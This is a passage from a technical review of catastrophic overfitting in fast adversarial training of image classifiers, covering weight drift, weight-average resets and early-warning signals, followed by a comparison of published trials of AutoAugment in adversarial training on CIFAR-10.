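Recomputing the batch-normalization statistics is a normal step for averaged networks, which makes it less suspicious that the result disappears without it. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), which introduced a popular form of weight averaging, makes an additional pass over the training data to recompute them. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found the same problem in ordinary training on CIFAR-100. Their slowest-moving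 averages failed with the stored statistics and recovered fully with recomputed ones.

Pan also recalculated the statistics for the current weights, and those networks still lost their robustness. Outdated statistics therefore cannot explain the collapse itself.

### From the average to the collapsed weights

To find out how the training loss changes between a robust network and a collapsed one, Pan built networks at intermediate points:

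$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta'+\alpha(\theta-\theta')$$

The interpolation gives the weight average at α = 0, the current weights at α = 1, and the point halfway between them at α = 0.5. Pan did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and generated new FGSM examples for every intermediate network.

The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along all 12 paths. On the six paths from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, changing most sharply at an α of around 0.6 to 0.8. A 73% fall would take a network from 45% accuracy to about 12%. Pan estimated that robustness was about ten times as sensitive as the training loss to movement in this direction.

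The training loss may be less flat than the 7.5% change makes it look. The training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which in its usual form sets the target probability to 64% for the correct class and 4% for each of the other nine. A network that matches those targets exactly has a loss of 1.44, and one that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If the plotted loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change from a loss of 1.9 is 0.14, or about a sixth of the range between those two values. That is still small compared with the drop of more than two-thirds in robustness.

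The attack-based explanation also predicts a flat FGSM loss, because FGSM no longer finds the harmful perturbations after a collapse. The interpolation also shows that no ridge of high training loss separates the robust weights from the collapsed ones, but it does not show whether the weights moved first or the attack failed first.

### Whether drift is an explanation

Pan offers three propositions to explain the drift and calls them informal. If the training loss is flat in some direction, the expected weight update in that direction is close to zero, so random batch sampling makes the weights wander there. Averaging the weights over time is supposed to cancel most of this wandering, so replacing the weights with their average would restore robustness and hardly affect the training loss.

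The claim about averaging does not follow as stated. Suppose the drift is the sum of T independent random steps, each with variance σ². The mean squared distance from the starting point then grows as σ²T. Pan states that the corresponding figure for the average shrinks as σ²/T, which is true of the average of the steps. A weight average, however, averages the positions that the weights pass through. For a simple average of T positions, the mean squared distance is roughly

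$$\frac{\sigma^2 T}{3},$$

which also grows. An exponential average with a decay of 0.9995 trails a steady drift by about 2,000 batches, or five epochs. This fits the logs better than cancellation does, because the averaged networks often collapsed too, only later.

The idea that the weights wander aimlessly also fits plain FGSM training poorly. Pan acknowledges that the drift there has a persistent direction and moves the average with it, so the assumption behind the second proposition fails. Yet the checkpoint study and the interpolation both used plain FGSM. The 7-point rise in clean accuracy within 100 batches also suggests a directed change, with the network improving on the easy images it now received.

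Pan's example of a flat direction is a change to the last layer that makes the network more confident without altering any of its answers. The gradient of the loss shrinks as confidence grows, which can stall short attacks. The example shows how a flat direction could arise, but Pan calls it a sketch and does not prove that trained networks follow this direction.

"Weight drift" is therefore a good description of what these measurements found, but a weaker account of why the drift begins.

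### How large the change is, and where

The drift has little effect on the training loss, but it can be large. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, measured how far the weights moved in each epoch while training a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 16-level step. In the three convolution kernels they plotted, the largest change came in the epoch when robustness collapsed.

They blame pixels whose gradients are close to zero. A slight change in the weights can flip such a pixel's perturbation from +8 to −8, and many such flips can produce a large weight update. As evidence, they found that the perturbations for the same batch changed abruptly around the collapse, and that this abrupt change disappeared when they set the smallest 35% of gradients to zero. However, they measured only once per epoch, so they could not tell whether the large weight change came before or after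 the loss of robustness.

*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* proposes a related cause, rapid growth of the mixed Hessian, which describes how the gradient with respect to the pixels changes when the weights change. This matrix also appears in the derivation by Golgooni and colleagues. In both accounts, a feedback between the weights and the attack grows stronger, which is easier to reconcile with a sudden collapse than random wandering is.

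Researchers also disagree about which layers matter. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained PreActResNet-18 with random-start FGSM at 16/255 and added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Before the collapse, noise in the early layers changed the loss least. As robustness fell, those layers were the first to become sensitive, and they ended up the most sensitive. The largest singular values of their kernels, which measure how strongly a kernel can amplify its input, almost tripled.

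The largest 10% of the weights in layers 1 to 5 of a collapsed network were removed to test whether the early layers were responsible for the collapse. FGSM accuracy dropped by 22 percentage points, while PGD accuracy rose only to 2.65%. Removing the largest 10% in layers 14 to 17 had less effect.

Pan instead found much of the change in the later part of the network. Eight convolution layers in the last two of its four stages accounted for 58% of the change, measured as energy. Restoring the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy on validation images from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with the original 40.9%. Restoring a random 20% lowered it to 1.0%. Pan concludes that the damage is spread across the network.

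The two findings may be compatible, because the later layers are much larger. The eight main convolutions in the last two stages of a standard ResNet-18 hold about 92% of its weights. If Pan counted these eight, and energy means the sum of squared changes, then 92% of the weights account for only 58% of the change. In that case, the average weight elsewhere in the network changed more, as Lin and colleagues would expect.

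Disabling the features a network uses to resist FGSM seems much easier than restoring its robustness. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, removing one first-layer channel was enough to ruin FGSM accuracy, but no edit to a few layers or weights has restored most of a network's PGD accuracy without further training.

Preventing outlying weights from forming works better than removing them afterwards. Zhao and colleagues compared their penalty on outlying weights with two simpler methods. A standard penalty on the squared size of all weights did not prevent the loss of robustness late in training. Clipping the outlying weights helped, but training remained unstable and could collapse again at any point. The comparison suggests that a minority of outlying weights matters more than the overall size of the weights, but it does not show how those outlying weights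 first arise.

### Warning signs before the fall

Pan also tested the networks every 50 batches and found an early warning. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy fell only afterwards. An epoch has about 383 batches, so the entire decline in the cosine can happen between two end-of-epoch tests.

This order of events favours an explanation that begins with the attack, because FGSM's perturbations already pointed away from the most harmful ones while the network was still robust. Comparing the directions of two attacks therefore gives earlier warning of a collapse than comparing the network's accuracy under them.

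The variance of the cosine also grew 150- to 280-fold in two runs over the last 3,000 batches before the fall. The correlation between successive measurements rose from about 0.7 to 0.88. Many systems show both changes as they approach a tipping point, a pattern known as critical slowing down. Similar statistics calculated once per epoch gave a warning in only 3 of the 11 collapsed benchmark runs.

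Other measures of the attack can warn of a collapse. PertAlign, the signal from the SORA experiments, gave a shorter warning than Pan's cosine but needs much less computation, because the cosine requires a PGD attack for every measurement. Tsiligkaridis (2022) used the distortion from a two-step attack, which measures how large the attack's perturbations are. That method runs the attack on a few batches and uses the distortion to choose the number of attack steps for the rest of the epoch.

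### Which images fail first

Pan tested whether every image fails at the same moment during the fall from 44% to 11%, which happened within 100 batches. At each checkpoint, Pan attacked the same 1,000 validation images from the same random starting points. Pan counted an image as lost at the first of three consecutive checkpoints at which the attack succeeded.

About 16% of the images that the network initially classified robustly stopped being classified robustly at least 100 batches before the median image. These images tended to have smaller margins, where the margin is the score for the correct class minus the next highest score. Their median margin at the first checkpoint was 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the others.

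A second, independently trained network lost robustness on images in a somewhat similar order. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.48 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order). The image therefore influences when the network fails on it, but much of the order varies from run to run.

Small margins alone do not show why robustness is falling, because any weakening of a network should affect borderline images first. Pan also tracked images with different margins separately, but this gave no earlier warning than the overall average.

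### Resetting the weights to their average

If the average is still robust when the network begins to fail, copying it back into the network might save the run. Pan's rule relies on the alarm described earlier, the drop in PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images, pₜ, from its best value so far:

$$g_t=\max_{s\le t}p_s-p_t$$

When this drop exceeds 8 percentage points, the code replaces θ with θ′ and training continues. At least three epochs must pass between resets, and each run may have at most five. The rule requires no extra tests, because the protocol already measures validation accuracy after every epoch to choose the final network.

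Pan's main experiments combined this rule with a random-start, one-step attack, rather than plain FGSM, and two penalties on the difference between the network's class scores for clean and attacked images. This training method produces highly robust networks when it succeeds, but two of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of four when the rule was used.

The table compares the CIFAR-10 results with several controls. Except in the last row, all runs used the method with the two penalties.

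| Treatment | Runs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 4 | About 50.7% in two runs, 7.5–7.6% in two |
| Reset after a drop of 8 points | 4 | 50.2–50.6% |
| Reset after a drop of 5 points | 4 | 50.4–50.7% |
| Reset after a drop of 3 points | 3 | 49.9–50.5% |
| Reset after a drop of 10 points | 1 | 7.94% |
| Reset at epoch 18, whatever the accuracy | 1 | 49.99% |
| Continuous weak pull towards the average | 5 | 50.1–50.5% in four runs, 7.14% in one |
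| Continuous pull 2.5 times as strong | 1 | 8.15% |
| Plain FGSM, reset after a drop of 8 points | 1 | 38.34% |

The fixed reset at epoch 18 used a seed that Pan knew would collapse soon afterwards without it. The reset worked almost as well as the automatic rule, so changing the weights rescues the run, and the accuracy test only determines when to change them.

That timing can be critical. With the same seed, the 8-point and 10-point rules produced identical runs through epoch 18. The 8-point rule triggered at the first abnormal epoch, and the network finished at 50.61%. The 10-point rule triggered one epoch later, and the network finished at 7.94%. By then, damaged weights made up too much of the average. At a decay of 0.9995, weights from the latest epoch make up about 17% of the average, and those from the latest two about 32%.

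Acting too early does much less harm than acting too late. The 3-point rule triggered ten unnecessary resets across three runs, but all three networks stayed robust. A threshold somewhat below 8 points might be safer, though there were too few runs to determine the best value.

### How much credit the reset deserves

Only one of the four runs under the 8-point rule triggered a reset, and it did so three or four times (the paper gives both figures). The other three never triggered one, so the rule had no effect on them.

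In one of those three runs, the code never performed a reset, yet the run finished at 50.40%, while the same seed collapsed without the rule. Something other than the reset must have made the two runs differ. Even extra measurements can do that, because they alter the sequence of random numbers. Comparing two collapses in four runs without the rule to none in four with it therefore overstates the direct evidence, which is mainly one seed that the reset rescued.

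The controls make that one rescue convincing, but they don't show why it worked. A reset both averages the weights and returns the network to an earlier state. Pan's controls do not include reloading the last healthy checkpoint, which would separate these effects. Morales-Brotons and colleagues tried regularly copying the average back into the network during ordinary training and found no benefit, because noisy updates soon undid the improvement. Returning to a state from before the damage may therefore matter more than the averaging.

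Resetting the weights fails most clearly with plain FGSM. Training with resets finished at 38.34%, about the same as the 37.28% that Pan and Yao report for plain FGSM with weight averaging and selection of the best checkpoint. Without a limit on resets, the code reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to an average that was itself deteriorating. The reset succeeds with a different training method, but plain FGSM is the one in which Pan measured the drift.

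Results on the harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, do not add support for the reset, because the main runs on both never triggered one. Without it, Pan's method reached 27.15% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on TinyImageNet, the best results among the fast methods compared.

### Collapses that validation misses

A rule based on validation accuracy can trigger only when that accuracy falls, so it would have missed one of the two unguarded collapses. That network had 59.2% PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images but only 25.6% PGD-50 accuracy on the test images. The cosine between its FGSM and PGD directions, measured on validation images, was a healthy 0.854.

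Pan's explanation is that the network had memorised the validation distribution. This is puzzling, because the validation images were not in the training data and should resemble the test images. The two PGD scores also come from attacks of different lengths, which may account for some of the gap. Running PGD-50 on the validation images would show how much.

The cosine did reveal another network whose validation accuracy was misleading. That network had 43.2% PGD-10 accuracy on validation images but only 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its cosine was 0.055. Multiplying validation accuracy by the cosine would have stopped the code from selecting it, but would have required one more measurement. Neither validation accuracy nor the cosine would have revealed the first collapse, so an occasional test with a much stronger attack is still necessary.

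### Collapse without AutoAugment

All of Pan's runs used only padded crops and horizontal flips. The three plain FGSM runs in the checkpoint study all collapsed, as did half of the unguarded runs with the two penalties. A collapse can therefore happen without AutoAugment. Testing whether AutoAugment makes a collapse more or less likely requires runs that differ only in the augmentation.

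## Trials of AutoAugment in adversarial training and why they disagree

Several groups have adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without AutoAugment, using the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Some found that AutoAugment makes a network more robust, while others found slight harm. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the groups compared, since AutoAugment can prevent most robust overfitting and still perform little better than flips and crops with early stopping.

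### The trials side by side

The earliest trial in the table below, from 2020, found slightly lower robust accuracy with AutoAugment. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, instead reported much less robust overfitting and higher PGD accuracy. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found lower robust accuracy in networks with weight averaging. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* also found a drop in robust accuracy and proposed a way to avoid it.

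Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, repeated the disputed comparison using AutoAttack. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tested AutoAugment on a training set enlarged with generated images.

The last column gives robust accuracy with flips and crops, then with AutoAugment. A WideResNet's name gives its depth and then its width multiplier, so WideResNet-34-1 is a tenth as wide as WideResNet-34-10. MultiTargeted and GAMA are strong gradient-based attacks.

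| Trial | Network | Training method | Extra images | Weight averaging | What "AutoAugment" included | Test attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 trial | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD-10 | None | No | Not specified | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | 50.80% → 50.37% |
| 2020 trial | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD-10 | 500,000 photographs | No | Not specified | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | 58.41% → 56.57% |
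| Tack and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | PGD-10 | None | No | Policy, flip, crop, Cutout | PGD-100 | 44.86% → 55.18% (last epoch) |
| Tack and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | TRADES | None | No | Policy, flip, crop, Cutout | AutoAttack | 46.32% → 46.03% (last epoch) |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | None | Yes | Not specified | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | 54.44% → lower (plotted without a figure) |
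| *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* | ResNet-18 | TRADES with a two-step attack | None | Yes | Policy, flip, crop | GAMA | 50.00% → 48.11% |
| *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* | WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES with a two-step attack | None | Yes | Policy, flip, crop | GAMA | 55.58% → 53.99% |
| Li and Spratling | PreActResNet-18 | PGD-10 | None | No | Policy, flip, crop, Cutout | AutoAttack | 42.46% → 48.71% (last epoch) |
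| Li and Spratling | WideResNet-34-1 | PGD-10 | None | No | Policy, flip, crop, Cutout | AutoAttack | 43.84% → 43.28% (last epoch) |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 1 million generated images | Yes | Cutout; other parts not specified | AutoAttack | 63.35% → 62.86% |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the rows differ in network, data and attack. Both large gains were measured at the last epoch of PGD-10 training on PreActResNet-18.

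### The gain over a baseline that has declined

Tack and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. AutoAugment raised final PGD-100 accuracy by 10.3 points and clean accuracy from 84.57% to 85.41%. Their plot of PGD-10 accuracy over time shows almost none of the usual decline after the learning-rate cuts.

The network trained with flips and crops had been much more robust earlier in the run, reaching 52.67% accuracy under PGD-100 at its best epoch. Measured against that checkpoint, AutoAugment's gain shrinks from 10.3 points to 2.5, so early stopping alone would have captured most of the improvement.

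Both comparisons are valid. Comparing last epochs shows how much AutoAugment reduces robust overfitting, while comparing AutoAugment with the best baseline epoch shows whether it is worth using when early stopping is available, as it nearly always is. Tack and colleagues were mainly interested in robust overfitting, whereas the trials that found AutoAugment reduced robustness used early stopping or compared best epochs.

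### Losses in wider networks

The 2020 trial is weak evidence that AutoAugment does harm when no extra images are used. AutoAugment lost 0.43 points, and repeated baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. RandAugment lost 3.4 points. With 500,000 extra photographs, the losses grew to 1.8 points for AutoAugment and 5.9 for RandAugment. The trial used both methods at their default settings, without adjusting them for adversarial training.

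Rebuffi and colleagues had reason to expect augmentation to help. They proposed that weight averaging works best when robust accuracy stays steady during training, because the average then combines networks that are all robust. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed steady, and with weight averaging it reached 57.50%, compared with 54.44% for flips and crops.

By the same reasoning, if AutoAugment prevents robust overfitting, it should benefit from weight averaging. But Rebuffi and colleagues found that AutoAugment and RandAugment both raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. They attribute this to both methods having been tuned for ordinary classification. They also adjusted the settings of CutMix, Cutout and Mixup to maximise robust accuracy, which gave those methods an advantage in the comparison.

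Weight averaging itself probably does not explain why the trials disagree. Li and Spratling repeated their experiments with weight averaging and compared the networks at their best epochs. AutoAugment was still slightly ahead on PreActResNet-18, at 49.53% against 49.18%, and still behind on WideResNet-34-1, at 43.44% against 45.71%.

### Generated images leave less to fix

Wang and colleagues drew 15,000 of the 50,000 images in each epoch from CIFAR-10 and the other 35,000 from a million images made by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. None of the five augmentation methods they tried produced a more robust model than the baseline of flips and crops. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.86% with AutoAugment and 63.12% with RandAugment, against 63.35% with the baseline.

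These differences are small but may be real. The standard deviation across five runs of the baseline was 0.12 points, so AutoAugment's deficit is about four standard deviations and RandAugment's about two. Wang and colleagues could not repeat every experiment, so RandAugment's deficit in particular is hard to distinguish from chance.

The generated images had already almost eliminated the decline in robust accuracy late in training. PGD-40 accuracy fell by 9.2 points between the best and last epochs without these images, but by only 0.2 points with a million of them. Because AutoAugment helps mainly by preventing this decline, it had almost nothing left to contribute, and any harm it did became easier to see.

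Wang and colleagues note that their results conflict with earlier research and suggest that the benefit of augmentation may depend on its implementation, but they did not compare implementations. The lack of robust overfitting is at least as plausible an explanation for their own results.

### The comparison repeated with AutoAttack

Li and Spratling tried to reconcile the gain that Tack and colleagues had reported with the earlier losses. They used the same training settings as Tack and colleagues and the complete original CIFAR-10 recipe, including Cutout. They measured robustness every ten epochs with PGD-10 and AutoAttack.

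AutoAugment overtook the baseline's best score under PGD-10 late in training, as Tack and colleagues had found. But it reached only 48.71% under AutoAttack, half a point above the baseline's 48.21%. Li and Spratling concluded that the impressive PGD result was misleading.

However, the 48.71% AutoAttack score is from AutoAugment's last epoch, while the 48.21% is from the baseline's best epoch. The table compares AutoAugment with the baseline at the same stages of training, with averages and standard deviations over three runs.

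| Network | Epoch | Flips and crops | AutoAugment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Best | 48.21 ± 0.57% | 49.15 ± 0.38% | +0.94 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Last | 42.46 ± 0.23% | 48.71 ± 0.22% | +6.25 |
| WideResNet-34-1 | Best | 45.11 ± 0.15% | 42.62 ± 0.28% | −2.49 |
| WideResNet-34-1 | Last | 43.84 ± 0.55% | 43.28 ± 0.12% | −0.56 |

AutoAugment reduced robust overfitting on PreActResNet-18. Between the best and last epochs, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by almost six points for the baseline but by less than half a point with AutoAugment. PGD overstated the benefit, but a last-epoch gain of 6.25 points is far too large to be noise.

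The advantage over early stopping is much less certain. It is 0.94 points if both networks stop at their best epochs and 0.50 if the AutoAugment network trains to the end, while the baseline's standard deviation is 0.57. Li and Spratling also chose the best epoch by PGD-10 accuracy on the test images, which can make best-epoch scores slightly too high.

Results for the same baseline differ between laboratories by more than the effect in dispute. In five runs by Tack and colleagues, the baseline's final accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 40.71%, 1.75 points below Li and Spratling's figure, although the training settings were supposed to be the same. The two groups used different software for AutoAttack, which may account for part of the gap. Comparing AutoAugment in one paper with a baseline in another could therefore create or hide a one-point advantage.

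### When PGD chooses the wrong checkpoint

Results for WideResNet-34-1 show a practical danger of relying on a short PGD attack. Late in training, the AutoAugment network's accuracy was above the baseline's best under PGD-10 but below it under AutoAttack. Early stopping normally protects robustness, but here it selected the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, which had 42.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.28% for the last epoch.

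This also made the measure of robust overfitting (best robust accuracy minus final robust accuracy) negative for AutoAugment on this network. It was −0.66 points, as if the network had improved after its best epoch. The negative value comes from a fault in the selection, as Li and Spratling also explain.

It is not clear why AutoAugment widens the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack. Gradient masking is a possible cause, and a result from Tack and colleagues may be relevant. They trained a network using TRADES with an added penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that made its predictions agree across different augmentations of an image. Its accuracy was 53.58% under PGD-100 but only 43.25% under AutoAttack, a gap of 10.3 points, compared with 4.5 for TRADES without the penalty.

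That network's average confidence on clean images was unusually low, at 0.37, while the other networks were all above 0.56. Tack and colleagues suspect that very low confidence makes a network vulnerable to AutoAttack. AutoAugment might have a milder version of this effect, since it makes the training images harder to classify, but none of the trials tested whether confidence explains the gap in PGD-10 training.

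AutoAugment does not always inflate PGD scores. In the experiments with generated images, PGD-40 and AutoAttack accuracy differed by 1.21 points with AutoAugment and 1.26 points with flips and crops. Even where the gap is wide, it is much smaller than in a collapsed network.

### One name for several recipes

Li and Spratling suspect that part of the disagreement comes from inconsistent use of the name AutoAugment. They and Tack and colleagues use it for the whole sequence of augmentations, including Cutout. In two earlier trials that Li and Spratling discuss, from 2019 and 2020, it seems to refer only to the policy. The 2019 trial added the policy to flips and crops, and the 2020 trial was described only as using the original setting, so either may have left out Cutout.

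Leaving out Cutout could matter a great deal, because Cutout alone accounted for about half of the last-epoch PGD gain that Tack and colleagues reported. The results in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* fit this explanation. Its recipe applies the AutoAugment policy followed by crops and flips, does not mention Cutout, and lost between 1.6 and 1.9 points.

The trials may also have used different policies, because AutoAugment has a separate one for each dataset. The 2020 paper attributes its poor results to augmentation methods that researchers had tuned mainly for ImageNet, so it may not have used the CIFAR-10 policy.

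But leaving out Cutout cannot explain every loss. Tack and colleagues used the full recipe with TRADES and found no benefit at the last epoch. Wang and colleagues describe their version as including Cutout, and it was still slightly worse than the baseline.

### Network capacity

The other cause that Li and Spratling suspect is the network's capacity, meaning how complicated a set of images it can learn to classify. To study this, they defined the hardness of an augmentation using a network trained without any:

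$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test images}}$$

Their network classified 46.93% of the original test images correctly under PGD-50. If an augmentation reduces this accuracy to 30%, its hardness is 46.93/30, or 1.56. A hardness of 1 would mean that augmented images are as easy to attack as the originals.

Moderately hard augmentation reduced robust overfitting and improved final robustness, but usually lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Even harder augmentation reduced overfitting further but lowered both clean and robust accuracy, because the network could no longer fit the training images well. The difficulty at which this happened depended heavily on the network.

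AutoAugment's effects on the two networks fit this account. It worked reasonably well on PreActResNet-18, but on the much narrower WideResNet-34-1 it reduced both robustness and best-epoch clean accuracy, which fell from 78.37% to 74.59%. TrivialAugment, a similar method that needs no search and that Li and Spratling rank as slightly harder, showed the same pattern. Its last-epoch robust accuracy was 48.62% on PreActResNet-18, close to AutoAugment's, but only 41.92% on WideResNet-34-1.

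Adjusting the augmentation to the network helped. Li and Spratling built a recipe called IDBH and tuned it for robust accuracy. It combines flips, a more varied crop, colour and shape changes, and random erasing. On PreActResNet-18, one version reached 50.74% under AutoAttack at its best epoch and 49.99% at the end of training, so a recipe with many of the same kinds of operation as AutoAugment can clearly beat early stopping. But IDBH gave no benefit when Wang and colleagues used it with generated images.

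Capacity is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement between laboratories. AutoAugment lowered the robust accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 in three separate trials, even though this network has far more weights than PreActResNet-18 and so should handle hard augmentation better. The larger of the two networks in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* did lose less than the smaller one, but only by 0.3 points.

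Li and Spratling suspect both causes but did not isolate either. Testing the naming explanation would require rerunning the 2020 trial with and without Cutout. Testing the capacity explanation would require varying only the width of one network, because PreActResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-1 also differ in depth and design.

### The role of TRADES

Tack and colleagues offer a different explanation for the losses, based on the training objective. TRADES adds its penalty on inconsistent predictions to the ordinary loss on clean images:

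$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f is the network's class probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A network can reduce the penalty by becoming less confident in all its predictions, since two nearly uniform predictions cannot differ much. Tack and colleagues found that strong augmentation lowered confidence considerably under TRADES, and they suspect that AutoAugment makes the images too hard for this objective.

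They then used flips and crops for the first 100 epochs and AutoAugment for the remaining 100. This raised final accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.50%, compared with 46.03% for AutoAugment throughout and 46.32% for flips and crops throughout. The switch coincided with the first learning-rate cut, just before robust overfitting usually begins. Even so, the network trained with flips and crops throughout had reached 49.32% at its best epoch, so stopping it there would have worked better than delaying AutoAugment.

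TRADES also overfits less than PGD-10 training, so augmentation has less overfitting to prevent. With flips and crops, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 3.0 points between the best and last epochs for TRADES and by 7.2 points for PGD-10 training. This could explain the lack of a gain even if low confidence played no part.

The training objective fits the pattern of results better than network capacity does. In every trial that used TRADES, robust accuracy was lower with AutoAugment, while results with PGD-10 training were mixed. Most of the TRADES trials also used weight averaging and several used wide networks, so the effect of the objective is hard to separate from the effects of these other choices when comparing laboratories. Tack and colleagues came closest to a controlled test by changing the objective while keeping the network and augmentation the same, but they reported only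 PGD accuracy for AutoAugment with PGD-10 training. Li and Spratling reported the missing AutoAttack results, which suggest that the benefit at the last epoch depends on the objective.

### Separate layers for simple and complex augmentation

*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* treats the problem as one of training on one kind of image and testing on another. It relies on a known upper limit for the error on test images:

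$$E_{\text{test}}\ \le\ E_{\text{aug}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d+\lambda$$

E_aug is the expected error on augmented images, d measures how much augmented images differ from test images, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single network of this type could achieve on both. Augmentation can reduce E_aug by preventing overfitting, but it also increases d. A network with limited capacity has a larger λ.

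The paper argues that d is a bigger problem in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A photograph of a dog with altered colours is still clearly a dog, so an ordinary classifier can learn from it. But an attack works on individual pixel values, and its perturbations for the altered photograph may differ greatly from those for the original. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it can't prove that a larger d caused the loss of robustness.

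Tests on augmented images offer some support. On test images edited with AutoAugment, a ResNet-18 trained with AutoAugment had 43.22% robust accuracy, while one trained with flips and crops had 37.07%. On unedited test images, the AutoAugment network had 48.11% and the other had 50.00%. Training with AutoAugment made the network more robust on the kind of images it was trained on, but not on unedited ones.

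The proposed method is called DAJAT, short for Diverse Augmentation-based Joint Adversarial Training. In its recommended form, it trains on three copies of each image:

1. The code makes one copy with flips and crops and two copies with AutoAugment followed by flips and crops.
2. It attacks each copy separately, using two attack steps.
3. It sends the simple copy through one set of batch-normalisation layers and the AutoAugment copies through another. All other weights are shared.
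4. It averages the TRADES losses of the three copies and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for them disagree.
5. After training, the network uses only the batch-normalisation layers for simple images.

The training loss is

$$L_{\text{DAJAT}}=\frac{L_{\text{simple}}+L_{\text{auto},1}+L_{\text{auto},2}}{3}+\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{simple}},\,p_{\text{auto},1},\,p_{\text{auto},2}\big)$$

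where each p is the set of class probabilities for one unattacked copy, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all three sets are identical. The code also perturbs the network's weights slightly during each update to find a solution that is less sensitive to small changes in them.

An invented example shows why separate batch normalisation can help. Suppose an internal signal averages 1.0 on simple images and 0.4 on AutoAugment images. With one simple copy and two AutoAugment copies of each image, a shared layer would store an average of 0.6. Ordinary test images resemble the simple copies, so the layer would subtract 0.6 from a signal that averages 1.0. A separate layer for the simple copies would store the correct average of 1.0.

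In a WideResNet-34-10 trained this way, the two sets of batch-normalisation layers differed near the start of the network but were similar near the end. This fits the idea that simple and complex copies differ mainly in low-level properties such as colour and contrast, and that later layers respond to features the copies share.

The paper reports that DAJAT balances clean and robust accuracy better than earlier methods with the same networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it beat every entry with the same network design. Adding more than two AutoAugment copies brought little further benefit. With three copies and two attack steps each, DAJAT needs six attack steps per image instead of the usual ten, and takes less computation than the version of TRADES it builds on.

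Mixing AutoAugment with flips and crops in every batch worked less well than flips and crops alone, so the way DAJAT combines them appears to matter. DAJAT also adds extra copies of each image and a penalty for disagreement between the predictions on them, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from AutoAugment. It does show that a training method that includes AutoAugment can produce robust networks.

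### No documented collapse in these trials

None of these trials reports catastrophic overfitting with AutoAugment, where robust accuracy falls to near zero. Some show small gains in robustness, and some PGD scores were inflated. Where AutoAugment lowered robustness by a stated amount, the loss was between 0.3 and 2.5 points. Its lowest score under AutoAttack was 42.62%, on the narrow WideResNet-34-1, and the standard deviation of 0.28 points over three runs rules out a collapse in any of them.

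The 2020 trial and those by Rebuffi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues could have missed a collapse because they used early stopping. A network could lose its robustness after the selected epoch without affecting the published score. The last-epoch scores from Tack and colleagues and from Li and Spratling are better evidence, because a lasting collapse would have lowered them. Testing with AutoAttack every ten epochs could still miss a brief collapse.

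A more important limitation is the strength of the training attack. Almost all the trials used ten attack steps, which rarely leads to catastrophic overfitting at this budget, even without AutoAugment. The two-step attack in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* comes closest to a risky setting, since each step is as long as the entire budget. The AutoAugment networks stayed robust, but the training method increased the budget gradually and the code smoothed the weights, both of which guard against gradient masking.

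None of the trials combined AutoAugment with plain or random-start FGSM, so it is still unknown whether AutoAugment makes a collapse more likely when the training attack is already weak.

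## Experiments that isolate one transformation

AutoAugment combines colour changes, shifts, rotations and other operations, so testing the whole policy cannot show which of them affects robustness. To find out, four groups trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one operation at a time, or added and removed a few, all using a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the two studies that give exact scores, the worst single AutoAugment operation still left robust accuracy at 46.4%. The single-operation evidence therefore shows losses of a few points rather than a collapse.

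### One RandAugment operation at a time

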